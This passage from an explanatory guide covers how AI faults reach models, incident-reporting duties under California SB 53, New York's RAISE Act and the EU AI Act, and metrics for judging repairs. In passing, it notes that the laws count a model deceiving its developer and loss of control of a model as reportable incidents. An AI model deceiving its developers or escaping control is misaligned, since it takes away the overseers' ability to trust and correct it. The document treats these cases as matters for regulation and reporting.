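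Less than two months later, unwanted instructions reached Grok by another route, a code update. A review that covered only direct edits to the prompt might not have caught them. It would be safer to test the complete text that the model receives after every change to any part of the system.

### When the law requires a report

Neither developer would have had to report these faults under the new American laws, which cover a small class of severe events. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act has a similar list, which includes certain cases in which a model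 deceives its developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Summaries of the California law differ on who must report. The Assembly's analysis and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) apply the duty to every frontier developer, meaning one whose model took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions only large ones, so it is safer for a smaller frontier developer to assume the duty applies. In both California and New York, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

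The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm, including serious damage to health or property and breaches of fundamental rights. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to monitor them after release under a written plan and to report serious incidents. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers should confirm which date now applies to their type of system.

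| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026 in the 2024 text; delay proposed |
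| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | Without undue delay | August 2025 |

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it runs from a later event. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the 72 hours run from a determination. California's period runs from discovery. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 June but doesn't determine until 20 June that it meets the legal definition, California's deadline would be 16 June and New York's 23 June. Developers therefore need to record when they discover an incident and when they make the determination.

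The public will learn little directly from the California reports, because the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymised and combined information once a year. Faults outside these laws can still have legal consequences. Bonk's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026) reports a ruling against the company in which liability did not depend on anyone having died.

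### Measuring whether repairs work

A developer can judge its process with four measures: time to detection, time to repair, recurrence, and the share of faults that users found first. In the railway example, detection took 47 hours from the editor's change, containment took another 2 hours, and the full repair reached everyone a week after detection. The company should report containment and repair separately, because a team that contains faults quickly has time to repair them carefully.

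Time to detection should be measured from the first bad answer, which engineers have to find by searching the logs. Counting from the first complaint would make the figure almost zero. The average can make a team look worse for finding an old fault. If a team finds nine faults after 2 days each and then uncovers one that is 300 days old, its average jumps from 2 days to about 32, while the median stays at 2. The company should publish the median and list the longest cases individually.

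Recurrence is the share of closed faults that return within a set period, perhaps 90 days. The figure depends on what counts as the same fault. If the railway company counts only identical questions, its narrow prompt fix will show no recurrences. It should count any failure with the same cause, even in another language or another part of the product. Grok's surname answer was a recurrence by this broader definition, because it came from the previous week's fault.

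Faults in Grok and AI Overviews became known mainly through users, and in 2025 and 2026 Anthropic's users noticed problems before the company's tests detected them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor health products. If users are the first to find a high share of faults, the developer's own tests are therefore missing too much.

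A fall in the share of faults found by users is harder to interpret, because users may simply be reporting less. Suppose users find 26 of 40 faults in one quarter, or 65 per cent, and the company's tests find the other 14. The company then moves its feedback button into a submenu. Next quarter the tests again find 14 faults but users report only 6, so the users' share falls to 30 per cent although the tests are no better. To check its tests without relying on user reports, the company can plant 20 known faults in a private copy of the assistant, without telling the testers, and count how many they find and how long each one takes.
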